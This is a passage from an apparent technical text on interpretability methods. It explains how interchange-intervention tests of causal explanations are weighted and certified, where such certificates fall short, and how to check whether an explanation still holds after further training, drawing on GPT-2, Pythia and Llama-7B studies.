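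Researchers also like to concentrate tests on cases where an explanation seems to fail. Suppose one difficult kind of swap makes up 10% of the declared distribution. The researcher draws half the tests from that distribution and half from the difficult kind alone, so difficult swaps make up 55% of the tests. To keep the average representative of the declared distribution, the researcher weights each difficult swap by 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, and every other swap by 0.90/0.45 = 2. Drawing some tests from the declared distribution prevents any weight from becoming very large.

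Asiaee applied the method to simplified versions of networks that recognise handwritten digits and to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The method certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between methods were too small for the data to support. The results depended on the choice of interventions. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5, so a certificate for one does not apply to the other.

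A certificate has other limits:

- It takes the mapping as given. The mappings that scored 100% on random networks could have earned excellent certificates for sentences with familiar names.
- It covers only the declared inputs. Those same mappings failed on new names.
- It concerns an average, so an explanation certified at 99% could still fail every time in a rare situation that matters for safety.

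The method therefore solves only one of the problems in this section, sampling error. Before relying on a certificate, a researcher still needs separate evidence that the mapping follows a pathway the network uses.

### Whether an explanation survives further training

A certificate also applies only to the network that was tested. After further training changes the weights, the explanation may fail the same test because the network computes its answer in another way, or because it does the same computation in a different place. In the addition network, training could move the sum of the leading pair from L3 to L2. Swapping L3 would then have no effect, although the explanation S = a + b would still be true.

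A researcher can tell these cases apart by testing the new checkpoint twice, once with the old mapping and once with a newly fitted one. If the old mapping fails and the new one works, the variable has probably moved. If both fail, the explanation is in doubt. The new mapping must be simple and work on unfamiliar inputs, because a flexible one could hide the change.

Sutter and colleagues showed how serious that last problem is by measuring interchange accuracy at successive checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The model began to learn the indirect-object task only around training step 3,000, but with the most complex mapping, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one before training began. A researcher who relied on that mapping would have concluded that the explanation held throughout training, even before the model had begun to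 learn the task. With linear mappings, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

This comparison tracks how well an explanation fits at each stage, but not whether a mapping found at one checkpoint still works at the next. Prakash and colleagues came closer to testing this directly in their study of box contents, which tested Llama-7B's circuit in models fine-tuned from it. The circuit still worked, but it did not account for everything the models fine-tuned on arithmetic could do. The experiment tested which heads are sufficient for the task, and a circuit can stay sufficient while the variables its heads carry change.
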